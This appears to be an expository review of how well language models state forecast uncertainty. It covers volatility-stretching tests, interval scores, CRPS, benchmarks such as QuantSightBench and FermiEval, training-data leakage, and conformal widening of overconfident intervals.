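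More data reduce the uncertainty about an average, but much of the uncertainty about the next observation remains. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 6 points, 25 months of data leave an uncertainty of 1.2 points about the long-run average and 6.1 points about next month's return. With 100 months, the figures are 0.6 and 6.0. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives that, in a normal model, the variance for a new observation falls towards the noise variance rather than zero. If a model keeps narrowing its interval for next month's return as the prompt includes more months of data, it is probably giving the uncertainty about the average instead.

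*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate these two sources of uncertainty in a language model's predictions. The method adds chosen queries to the prompt to get an upper bound on the uncertainty inherent in the task, and thus a lower bound on the uncertainty due to limited data.

The width of the distribution should also depend on the forecast horizon. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent step. The variances of the steps add, so if each step has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation after h steps is σ√h, and an interval doubles in width when the horizon is four times as long. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a study of disagreement among AI forecasts, uses this rule to scale the volatility of 60 daily returns to the forecast horizon, but notes that the rule is a convention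 and doesn't imply that returns are independent.

Intervals widen more slowly for quantities that tend to return to a normal level. If half of each deviation from the average carries over to the next period, an interval four periods ahead should be only 15% wider than one for the next period. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) includes a real example in which Chronos, a model built for time series, forecasts bike rentals. With the paper's correction, intervals for five to eight periods ahead were 18% wider than those for one to four periods ahead, and coverage was 93.5% at both ranges. For a random walk, the later intervals would have needed to be about 65% wider than the earlier ones.

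### Stretching a series

The cleanest test changes the volatility of a series and nothing else. For a series with mean m, the researcher replaces each value y with

y′ = m + k(y − m).

With k = 2, the returns 3, −1, 5 and 1% become 4, −4, 8 and 0%. The mean is still 2% and the ups and downs come in the same order, but the standard deviation has doubled. The researcher shows each version in a separate conversation, asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles of the next value, and fits the line

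log(interval width) = a + β × log(standard deviation of the series).

The slope β, or width response, is the percentage change in width for a 1% change in standard deviation. A slope of 1 means the width changes in proportion to the standard deviation, and a slope of 0 means the width does not respond to volatility.

Standard forecasting methods have a slope of 1 because of a property called affine equivariance. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes it as the requirement that multiplying a series by s and adding c should do the same to its forecast. Many common models have this property, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it holds for the whole distribution, both ends of the interval end up k times as far from m, so the width increases by a factor of k.

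Suppose a model gives 90% intervals of 14, 18 and 24 points for versions of a series with standard deviations of 3, 6 and 12%. The slope is ln(24/14)/ln(12/3), or 0.39, so doubling the volatility widens the interval by about 31%. If the logarithm of the width has a standard deviation of 0.15 between identical runs, ten runs of each version give this slope a standard error of about 0.05. The slope may also differ between series, so the test needs many series.

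To keep the comparison fair, all versions should have the same number of decimal places. Stretching returns is safer than stretching prices because a stretched price series can go below zero, though stretched returns must still stay above −100%. Stretching also moves the last value and any trend away from the mean, so the model's best guess may change, but this is not a problem because the test uses only the width. Stating the standard deviation in one version of the prompt helps show whether a low slope comes from poor arithmetic, since the model no longer has to estimate the volatility from the list.

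### Why a slope below 1 can be right

A forecaster who knows something about the asset shouldn't rely entirely on the sample. If a large company's shares usually have a monthly standard deviation of about 6%, two calm years are partly luck, so the forecast should be wider than those two years suggest. After two volatile years, it should be narrower than they suggest.

A standard model makes this precise. When both the mean and the variance of normal data are unknown, the distribution for the next value is a t distribution, as in an example in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025). Let s be the standard deviation of the n values shown, s₀ the standard deviation the forecaster expected beforehand, and ν₀ roughly the number of observations that this expectation is worth. With no prior knowledge of the mean, the squared scale of the t distribution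 is

(1 + 1/n) × (ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)s²)/(ν₀ + n − 1).

The width response at any point is the data's share of the sum in the numerator:

(n − 1)s²/(ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)s²).

The table applies the formula to 25 monthly returns. The middle forecaster expected a standard deviation of 6% and gives that expectation the same weight as the data (ν₀ = 24).

| Standard deviation of the returns shown | 90% interval, no prior knowledge | 90% interval, equal weight on prior knowledge | 90% interval, standard deviation known to be 6% |
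|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.5 points | 16.2 points | 20.1 points |
| 6% | 20.9 points | 20.5 points | 20.1 points |
| 12% | 41.9 points | 32.5 points | 20.1 points |
| Width response | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three forecasters behave correctly given what they know, so a slope of 0.39 doesn't by itself prove that a model neglects volatility. A forecaster with prior knowledge worth about 40 months would have the same slope.

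Three further comparisons can separate prior knowledge from neglect. The first is to show more data. With 97 months instead of 25, the middle forecaster's slope rises from 0.5 to 0.77, while the slope of a model that neglects volatility would change little. The second is to remove the asset's name and call the numbers readings from an unidentified instrument, which should bring the slope close to 1. The third is to compare the slopes at low and high volatility. The middle forecaster's slope is 0.34 between standard deviations of 3% and 6%, and 0.66 between 6% and 12%, because very volatile data outweigh the prior expectation. A model that only moves a little way from a habitual width needn't show this increase.

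### Changes of regime, conflicting sources and longer horizons

Stretching the data doesn't cover every way that real evidence can be volatile. To test a change of regime, a researcher can take 30 calm monthly returns with a standard deviation of 2% and 30 turbulent ones with a standard deviation of 6%, both with the same mean, and show them in either order. Both orders contain the same 60 numbers, so a forecaster who weights them equally gives intervals of the same width. A forecaster who expects the latest conditions to continue unchanged gives an interval three times as wide when the turbulent months come last as when the calm months do. Giving the recent half 80% of the weight reduces that ratio to 1.7. A ratio below 1 would be hard to defend. If the prompt also says that a new policy began after month 30, the older data should count for less and the ratio should rise.

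When sources conflict, the correct distribution depends on what the prompt says about their reliability. Suppose that in one version of a prompt, two sources forecast inflation of 2% and 4%, and in another, both forecast 3%. If the prompt says that the sources make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined forecast is 3% with a standard deviation of 0.71 in both versions. As with the laboratory scale, the errors have a known size, so a disagreement of 2 points adds no uncertainty. If the prompt doesn't mention reliability, the disagreement suggests that at least one source is inaccurate, and the distribution should widen. A gap of 6 points should widen it even if the prompt states the sources' accuracy, because sources that accurate would almost never differ by that much.

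To test the effect of the horizon, the researcher can ask for 90% intervals for a share price 1, 4 and 16 trading days ahead. If daily returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the widths should be about 5%, 10% and 20% of the price, so the slope of log width against log horizon should be 0.5. The return on one particular day is a good control. It is roughly as uncertain 16 days ahead as it is tomorrow, so the slope should be close to 0. A model that gives the same slope for both questions may be widening its intervals with the horizon regardless of the quantity being forecast.

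### GPT-4o and the financial officers' question

No published study appears to have scaled up the variation in a series and measured how much a language model's stated distribution widened. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence on stated intervals in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, which used the older model GPT-4o. They chose 100 random months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks in each month, ten from each size group. They gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed "financial asset". Then, using Duke University's questions for financial officers, they asked for the next month's expected return and the low and high values that bound an 80% interval.

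Over 9,959 stock-months, the resulting 80% intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same historical returns would have contained it 79.0% of the time. The model's intervals were also slightly narrower, averaging 23.4 percentage points compared with 25.5, because their upper ends were lower. The average high value was 11.9%, against a historical 90th percentile of 14.5%, while the average low value of −11.5% was slightly below the historical 10th percentile of −11.0%.

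The widths clearly varied with the data. The table compares their spread across stocks.

| Position among the stock-months | Model's interval (points) | Historical range from 10th to 90th percentile (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Median | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| 95th percentile | 41.2 | 48.9 |

The two measures are almost equal for calm stocks, so the shortfall is mainly in the volatile ones. If the stocks rank in the same order on both measures, the figures imply a width response of ln(41.2/12.2)/ln(48.9/12.1), or about 0.87. The response would be lower if the rankings matched less closely.

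Chen and colleagues also regressed the model's bounds on the percentiles of past returns. The lower bound rose by 0.81 points for each one-point rise in the historical 10th percentile and depended little on most of the others. The upper bound depended more on the 80th percentile (0.49) than on the 90th (0.32), which helps to explain why it was too low. It also had a coefficient of −0.14 on the 10th percentile, so it rose when the 10th percentile was lower, as one would expect from a forecaster who assumes that returns are roughly symmetric. If returns are normally distributed, an extra point of standard deviation widens the historical range by 2.6 points, and the coefficients imply that it widens the model's interval by about 2.1. Relative to their average widths, the model's interval widens about 0.9 times as much as the historical range, which is close to the estimate from the table.

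Both estimates compare different stocks, which differ in more than volatility, so they are weaker evidence than a stretching test. A response slightly below 1 may also be sensible, since some extreme months in any ten-year sample are bad luck. Separate coverage figures for calm and volatile stocks would help distinguish sensible caution from neglect of volatility. Caution would keep coverage near 80% in both groups, while neglect would make it too low for the volatile stocks. The published coverage is for the whole sample.

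The financial officers did far worse. According to Chen and colleagues, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found that actual returns fell within the officers' 80% intervals only 36% of the time. But the comparison is uneven:

- The officers forecast the S&P 500 over a year, whereas the model forecast individual stocks over a month.
- The model had up to 120 past returns in its prompt, and a forecaster could score well just by copying two percentiles from them. The officers' survey supplied no such list.
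- All the officers in a survey round forecast the same market return, so one crash could make nearly all of them miss at once. The model's forecasts covered thousands of different stock returns.

A fairer comparison would give people the same data. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) cite research by Hartzmark and Sussman in which people did better when they saw historical returns. Their intervals still changed too little with the requested confidence level. GPT-4o's intervals widened as the requested level rose from 60% to 98%, but they remained narrower than the historical ranges, especially at the higher levels, where the long upper tail of stock returns matters most.

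The later version also has worse results for the same model. In a new sample of 485 valid forecasts, the model's 80% intervals contained 69.3% of the actual returns and had an average width of 21.1 points. Intervals based on historical percentiles contained 78.0% and had an average width of 24.8 points. Returns exceeded the model's high value 19.3% of the time, about twice as often as they should have. The historical benchmark hardly changed between the two samples, so more turbulent outcomes can't explain most of the decline. Chance may explain part of it, since the new sample covers only 50 months and stocks tend to rise and fall together. OpenAI may also have changed the model without changing its name.

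Chen and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, including advice to reason step by step and to imagine a histogram before answering. Each time, the upper bound stayed well below the historical 90th percentile. They repeated some of their other experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview, but in those they asked the models only whether the market would rise or fall. We therefore don't know how current models would answer the interval question.

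### Does uncertainty follow ambiguity?

A forecaster can also be uncertain because it has too little evidence. In their experiments on curves, Lei and Cooper tested whether the model was most uncertain where the few points it saw allowed the widest range of curves, a property they call uncertainty alignment.

To measure the ambiguity, they generated many curves of the stated type, kept those that passed close to the given points, and calculated the variance of the remaining curves at each location. They measured the model's uncertainty at the same locations in two ways, by the variance of its repeated answers and by how low a probability it assigned to the digits in its answer. Alignment is the rank correlation between the ambiguity and either measure of uncertainty. With a neutral prompt, alignment was often weak or negative. Warning the model that many curves fit a few points improved alignment,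 but much less when the model answered all the questions together.

However, a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee the right widths. Suppose the correct standard deviations at three locations are 1, 2 and 4, and a model's are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The rank correlation is 1, but the slope of the model's log width against the correct log width is only 0.13. Lei and Cooper also didn't ask for stated intervals. Their data were mostly free of noise, so the results concern gaps in the evidence, not volatility.

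They then revealed the points one at a time and recorded the model's accuracy and its average confidence in the digits it wrote. Confidence dipped as the first points appeared and recovered later. It reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative points came first. When those points came last, the model stayed confident for longer without improving much. A point that contradicted the others caused a sudden drop in accuracy and unstable confidence. The model recovered least when this point appeared late and few consistent points followed it.

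Lei and Cooper treat the dip as a sign that the model was revising its beliefs, since an additional exact point can only rule curves out. A Gaussian process, which they used for comparison, became steadily more certain when the points didn't conflict. But ruling out possibilities can make a reasonable forecaster less certain. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to a height of exactly 2 and spreads the other 10% evenly from 0 to 10. The standard deviation is 1.3, but it rises to 2.9 if a new point rules out 2, even though fewer possibilities remain. Similarly, one surprising month of returns can raise the estimated volatility.

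The effect of order is a more serious problem. When the same points came in a different order, the language model could make different predictions, while the Gaussian process ended in the same state. Chen and Glasserman (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, found a related fault in small models that they trained on a simulated stock exchange. In the simulation, what came next depended only on the current list of buy and sell orders, but the models' forecasts also depended on how that list had come about. A simple table of frequencies built from the same data largely avoided this fault on one of their tests. In real time series, order often carries information, as in the regime test, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether it should affect the answer.

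### Why rescaled data can't answer the question

Coherence tests on stock returns may seem to offer more evidence, because they ask for whole distributions for stocks with very different volatility. But Andrews and Sarkar divided each stock's returns by their standard deviation, s, before showing them to the model. A calm stock and a wild one therefore have equally scattered numbers in the prompt. If a model's interval has a width of w in these units, its width in actual returns is s × w, and

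log(s × w) = log s + log w.

A model that gives every stock the same w has a width response of exactly 1, so it appears to respond perfectly to volatility even if it never uses it. The prompt states s on a separate line, so a model could adjust w for it, but it could also overlook that line and still get the perfect score. Rescaling is useful for comparing coherence across stocks, but it means the researcher has already made the adjustment that a volatility test is meant to measure.

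Other experiments vary how a series behaves but collect only point forecasts. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) shows a model 40 past values and varies how strongly each depends on the one before. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a similar design and finds that the model overreacts most to recent values when shocks fade quickly and least in a random walk. Chen and colleagues simulated market returns with correlations between successive months from −0.9 to 0.9. GPT-4o's weight on the latest return hardly changed, going from 5.9 to 6.6 in their regressions. A model that misjudges how long shocks last may also misjudge how quickly uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, but point forecasts can't show whether it does.

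The closest study that uses text instead of numbers is *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025). It simulated how market participants would interpret European Central Bank press conferences, and compared their disagreement with the volatility of interest rates afterwards. One test used 90 conferences, 30 each from the calmest, middle and most volatile thirds. The simulated disagreement was too high at every maturity. Adding historical context to the prompt reduced the average error by about 19% for two-year rates and 41% for ten-year rates. But disagreement between simulated people isn't the same as one forecaster's uncertainty. Correcting the average level also doesn't show that the response to volatility is right, because halving every simulated value would leave the slope of log disagreement against log volatility unchanged. Benchmarks with real outcomes, such as *QuantSightBench* (2026),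 can compare interval widths with errors, but they don't vary volatility alone.

The experiment in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) could test this with one extra question. Models played 67 managers who saw 30 weeks of demand for a product and forecast the next week. In the stable condition, demand varied around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 10 units. In the unstable condition, the level also moved each week by a random step with a standard deviation of 40. A forecaster who knew these rules would give a 90% interval about 33 units wide in the stable condition and 139 units wide in the unstable one. Asking the simulated managers for their 5th and 95th percentiles would show how close a model comes to that fourfold difference.

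## Comparing stated distributions with outcomes and correcting them

A distribution can be coherent and respond sensibly to volatility but still be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare it with outcomes. This requires a suitable score and questions whose answers weren't in the model's training data or prompt. If the intervals are too narrow, the researcher can use past misses to widen later ones.

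### Coverage, the interval score and the CRPS

For N questions with intervals from lᵢ to uᵢ and outcomes yᵢ,

coverage = (number of questions with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / N.

If a model's 90% intervals are calibrated and the outcomes are independent, coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points over 100 questions and about 1 point over 1,000.

Coverage ignores both the width of the intervals and the size of the misses. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, counts both. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

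interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of a miss costs 20.

| 90% interval | Outcome | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 22 | 10 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 50 |
| 8 to 24 | 22 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 to 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 to 24 | 15 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The wider interval scores 34 points better if the outcome is 22 and 6 points worse if it is 15.

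The factor 2/α makes the score proper, by the same balancing argument as for the pinball loss, so the best bounds for a 90% interval are the forecaster's 5th and 95th percentiles.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole CDF:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 0 for values of x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. This step is the CDF of a forecaster who knew the outcome, so the CRPS measures how far the stated CDF is from perfect knowledge. For a single number with no spread, it equals the absolute error. If the two intervals in the table come from normal distributions and the outcome is 22, the CRPS is 5.3 for the narrower one and 3.8 for the wider one. A point forecast of 15 would score 7.

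The CRPS separates the two forecasts much less than the interval score does because it gives every quantile equal weight. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1, while the interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for just the two bounds. With only a few percentiles, a researcher can approximate the CRPS from their pinball losses, as Lee and colleagues do in their simulated worlds. It is useful to report the interval score as well when the tails matter, since a poor 95th percentile barely affects the CRPS.

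### Quantities of very different size

Suppose one question has an interval of 100 to 200 and an outcome of 220, and another has an interval of 100 million to 200 million and an outcome of 220 million. The interval scores are 500 and 500 million, so their average depends almost entirely on the second question.

Replacing l, u and y with their logarithms solves this. Both forecasts then score ln 2 + 20 × ln 1.1, or 2.6. The score remains proper because taking logarithms preserves order, so the 95th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95th percentile.

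The log version doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as inflation and stock returns. It also penalises small misses near zero heavily. An outcome of 0.2% with an upper bound of 0.1% gets the same penalty as an outcome of 200 with an upper bound of 100. The alternative is to divide each score by a typical size for that quantity. The divisor has to be fixed in advance, because dividing by the outcome itself would reward forecasters for giving answers that differ from what they believe.

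### A thousand questions from the news

*QuantSightBench* (Jeremy Qin and Maksym Andriushchenko, April 2026) is a benchmark that applies the log interval score to 1,000 questions generated from news articles. One question was about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. The 11 models tested included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. In the main test, the models could search a fixed collection of older articles before giving a 90% interval.

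No model's coverage came close to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain even Gemini's 11-point shortfall, though it could explain much of the difference among the top three.

Low coverage had different causes in different models. GPT-5.1 covered almost as many outcomes as GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but had a clearly better interval score, so it placed its intervals better. Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals but covered only 68.0% of outcomes, which suggests that many of those intervals were in the wrong place.

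Coverage was worse for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Some of this decline could occur even with calibrated forecasts, because questions are grouped by outcome. Surprisingly large outcomes are more likely both to be in a high group and to be above the interval. This grouping effect is probably small when quantities range from fractions to billions, so the models seem to have trouble with scale. Grouping questions by the model's median forecast would avoid the grouping effect.

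Every model tended to give wider intervals when its midpoint was further from the true value, which helps readers tell risky forecasts from safe ones. But Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the interval width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value raises both ratios, so part of the relationship comes from the calculation itself.

### Requested level and interval width

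If a forecaster's distribution is normal, a 95% interval should be 1.5 times as wide as an 80% interval. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three gave wider intervals at the higher levels, but not wide enough, so the gap between requested and actual coverage grew.

The level in the prompt still mattered. Without it, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its log interval score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6's coverage fell from 73.6% to 67.0%.

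The intervals from older and smaller models hardly changed with the requested confidence level. Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from 1,000 Science Olympiad estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They used half the questions to fit corrections and half for testing. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63%, 59% and 64% at requested levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The format may have contributed, because both bounds had to be whole powers of ten, so the smallest possible change to a bound was a factor of ten.

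Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They asked for intervals at confidence levels from 60% to 95% on almost 7,000 questions about finance, medicine and general knowledge. On the general questions, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 68.9% at the 60% level and 67.1% at the 95% level, so its intervals were too wide at 60% and much too narrow at 95%. On the finance questions, its coverage rose only from 17.0% to 21.1% between the same two levels.

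They also found correlations of only −0.01 to 0.01 between the requested level and the length of the interval. This appears to contradict QuantSightBench, but it is weak evidence because the calculation pools raw lengths for answers that range from single digits to trillions. A forecaster who widened every interval by a factor of 2.3 between the 60% and 95% levels, as a normal distribution requires, would show a correlation of only about 0.006 if one question in 2,500 had intervals vastly longer than all the others. Dividing each interval by its length at the 60% level would have given a fair test.

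Pooling can't explain the flat coverage, since every question counts equally toward coverage. The models were also older than those in QuantSightBench and the questions had fixed answers, and these two differences probably matter more. If a model either knows an answer or is far off, modest widening turns few misses into hits. On news forecasts, more outcomes fall just outside the bounds.

### A possible reason for the plateau

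Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of its distribution each time it answers. If that part holds a share β of the probability and the model gives a correct 1 − α interval for it, the interval covers β(1 − α) of the full distribution. With β = 0.65, a 90% interval covers 58.5% and a 99% interval covers 64.4%, and no requested level can raise coverage above 65%.

Under this theory, if the slice varies at random between replies, a researcher can correct the interval by asking many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that these converge to the right 90% interval whatever the value of β. They didn't try this on their benchmark, but an experiment by Bahaj and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Averaging the bounds of three GPT-4o-mini intervals left coverage about the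 same or slightly lower. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound raised coverage from 18% to 34% on finance, from 60% to 71% on medicine and from 68% to 76% on general knowledge. The theory predicts such an improvement, but so does any theory in which the replies differ, because combining intervals this way can only widen them. Coverage also stayed far too low on finance, where the models were probably missing facts.

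### Intervals from token probabilities

FermiEval also tests intervals computed from the model's token probabilities rather than stated by the model. The model answers with a single integer, the power of ten, and the researcher reads the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. The researcher rescales the probabilities of the integers among them to add up to 1, then collects integers from the most likely down until their total probability passes the target, such as 90%. The interval runs from the smallest collected integer to the largest.

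For GPT-4o-mini, these intervals covered 85%, 89% and 90% of answers at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, much better than the stated intervals. The model's digit probabilities therefore contained uncertainty that its written bounds left out. But coverage again levelled off, perhaps because an answer outside the top 20 tokens gets no probability. At the 90% level, these intervals also had a worse interval score than the stated ones, so the extra coverage did not make up for the extra width.

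Temperature scaling can adjust such a distribution afterwards, using the same formula as the sampling temperature. At T = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 47%, 33% and 19%. The researcher chooses the T that gives the best average interval score on questions with known answers, then uses it for new ones. Changing T makes all the distributions flatter or sharper, but it never changes which answer is most likely, so it can't correct a bias towards low or high values.

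### More reasoning and more searching

The effect of reasoning effort on coverage differed between models in QuantSightBench. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals when the prompt included background information but the model couldn't search.

| Model | Low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
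| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | not offered | 65.0 |

Only Opus 4.5 had a large gain. In another April 2026 study, Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort on population statistics. They varied the effort of nine models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which don't reason before answering, served as controls. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, but Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

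The type of question may explain the difference. A model can reason from background facts about a news story to a projection, but reasoning can't replace a missing figure such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The errors on US health questions are consistent with this. The models' median estimate of a percentage was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An interval around 18% has to be very wide to include 40%, so misplaced centres explain much of the low coverage of these models' 95% intervals.

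Search also helped in one study and hurt in the other. In QuantSightBench, access to news articles improved coverage and interval scores, especially for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, answers with web search beat answers without it only 39.8% of the time, and search raised the median error by 140% for Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. News articles provide evidence about a coming event, but web pages about personality or health often give figures for a different group or definition, which may have made the estimates worse.

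Pooled across the models in QuantSightBench, coverage was about 86% after one round of searching and 65% after five. The models probably searched longer on harder questions, so the number of searches is a poor guide to how much searching helps.

### The models of late 2026

Newer models have done much better on at least one task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dated November 2026, Eva Vivalt gave six models the registered plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the results. The main sample has 1,459 results from 36 papers. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. GPT-5.1's contained 65.3%, and it was the only model whose coverage differed clearly from 80%. Errors also tended to be larger when the intervals were wider.

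GPT-5.1 fell about 15 points short of the requested level in both QuantSightBench and Vivalt's study, which suggests that the newer models' better results there reflect better calibration and not just easier questions. But Opus 4.6 fell 16 points short on QuantSightBench's news questions and at most about 5 on Vivalt's treatment effects, so the task also affects calibration. This may be because study plans often state the sample size, from which a model can work out part of the uncertainty, and because Vivalt's prompts told the models to allow for sampling variation. Vivalt's results also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because results from the same paper are related and only 21 papers were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra.

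Other recent tests still show coverage well below the stated level. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained only 46 to 54% of those results. Giving the forecaster more information widened the intervals but did not bring coverage up to 80%. In one earlier round, the average width of the intervals for accuracy rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, while coverage rose only from 59.2 to 61.3%.

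Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on a simulated strategy game, using the lowest reasoning setting where possible. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained 22 to 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. The errors were mostly underestimates. At 150 turns ahead, 55.8% of outcomes were above the 75th percentile, compared with 25% for a calibrated forecaster. On historical US measles cases, 82.3% were above it at 20 weeks.

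The models apparently didn't expect growth that was barely visible early in the game. A simple benchmark that added the average change from other games to the current value had an excess CRPS (the score beyond what the true distribution would get) of 0.070, against 0.402 for the best model. The benchmark used information that the models lacked, but a forecaster who doesn't know how such games develop should give wider intervals, so the missing information doesn't justify the models' low coverage.

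### When the model already knows the outcome

A model whose training data include the outcome can give a narrow interval around the right number. Its coverage and interval score will be excellent, but they measure memory and are weak evidence of how well it would forecast next year. Partial knowledge also distorts the test, because a model may not remember the inflation rate for a particular month of 2022 but still know that prices surged that year.

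The obvious solution is to choose questions from after the training data ends, but that date can be unclear. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 has reliable knowledge through May 2025 and training data through August 2025. The later date is the safer cutoff. Lee and colleagues argue that a competitive benchmark can't rely on companies' stated dates.

Later information can also reach a model through search. El Lahib and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that a search engine's date filter can let such information through. For example, a page may keep its original date after an update. To avoid this, QuantSightBench uses a fixed collection of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025, questions that resolve between September 2025 and January 2026, and models with stated knowledge cutoffs before September 2025.

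A question can resolve late and still have an answer that was already known. One of QuantSightBench's sample questions asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. The answer, $300 billion, has been public since a UN summit in November 2024. Questions like this should raise coverage, so the headline figures may understate the models' overconfidence about questions that were still open.

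To screen for leaks, Vivalt left out papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models whether they recalled a result. They recalled none for the papers in the sample but some for papers she had excluded, so the question could detect at least some leaks. She then removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best. The remaining forecasts still beat a simple average of other papers' results, which makes it unlikely that a few leaked papers explain the models' accuracy.

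Another solution is to ask about derived statistics, such as the subgroup figures in OpenEstimate and in Hobor and colleagues' study, because a model that has seen the raw data is still unlikely to have seen the answer. These questions give results immediately, but they test uncertainty about the present, not the future. Simulated worlds avoid the problem of previously seen answers more completely, because their outcomes don't exist until someone runs the simulation.

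### Widening intervals with conformal prediction

If a model's intervals have missed too often in the past, a researcher can widen new ones by an amount calculated from those misses. Conformal prediction does this without any assumption about the shape of the distribution and without access to the model's internals. For 90% intervals and 99 past questions, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a miss score for each past question, s = max(l − y, y − u). This is the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval, or a negative number if it fell inside. For an interval of 10 to 20, an outcome of 22 scores 2 and an outcome of 15 scores −5.
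2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
3. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that score. If it is 3, an interval of 10 to 20 becomes 7 to 23.

This rank works because, if the new question is similar to the old ones, its miss score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 scores are sorted from smallest to largest. The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and the outcome lies inside the widened interval exactly when it is.

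The formula requires at least 9 past questions for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and no finite interval has the guarantee. The minimum of 15 per group that Hobor and colleagues recommend is therefore too small for their 95% intervals. They set aside about 30 questions per group. At that size the formula selects the largest score, so a single bizarre answer could determine the width of every corrected interval. Larger samples also make coverage more reliable. With 99 past questions, the long-run coverage of the corrected 90% intervals typically differs from 90% by about 3 points, depending on which questions were in the sample.

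Adding the same amount to every interval doesn't work when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. The researcher can instead use logarithms or scale each error by the model's own interval. Hobor and colleagues divide the distance between the outcome and the best guess by the interval's width, take q to be the ratio at the rank required for the target coverage, and extend the new interval q original widths to each side of the best guess. Their q was typically between 2 and 5, so the corrected intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals. Coverage then came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset.

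The correction also improved the interval score in FermiEval, where Epstein and colleagues fitted it on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores, measured in powers of ten.

| Requested level | Stated intervals | Token-probability intervals | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

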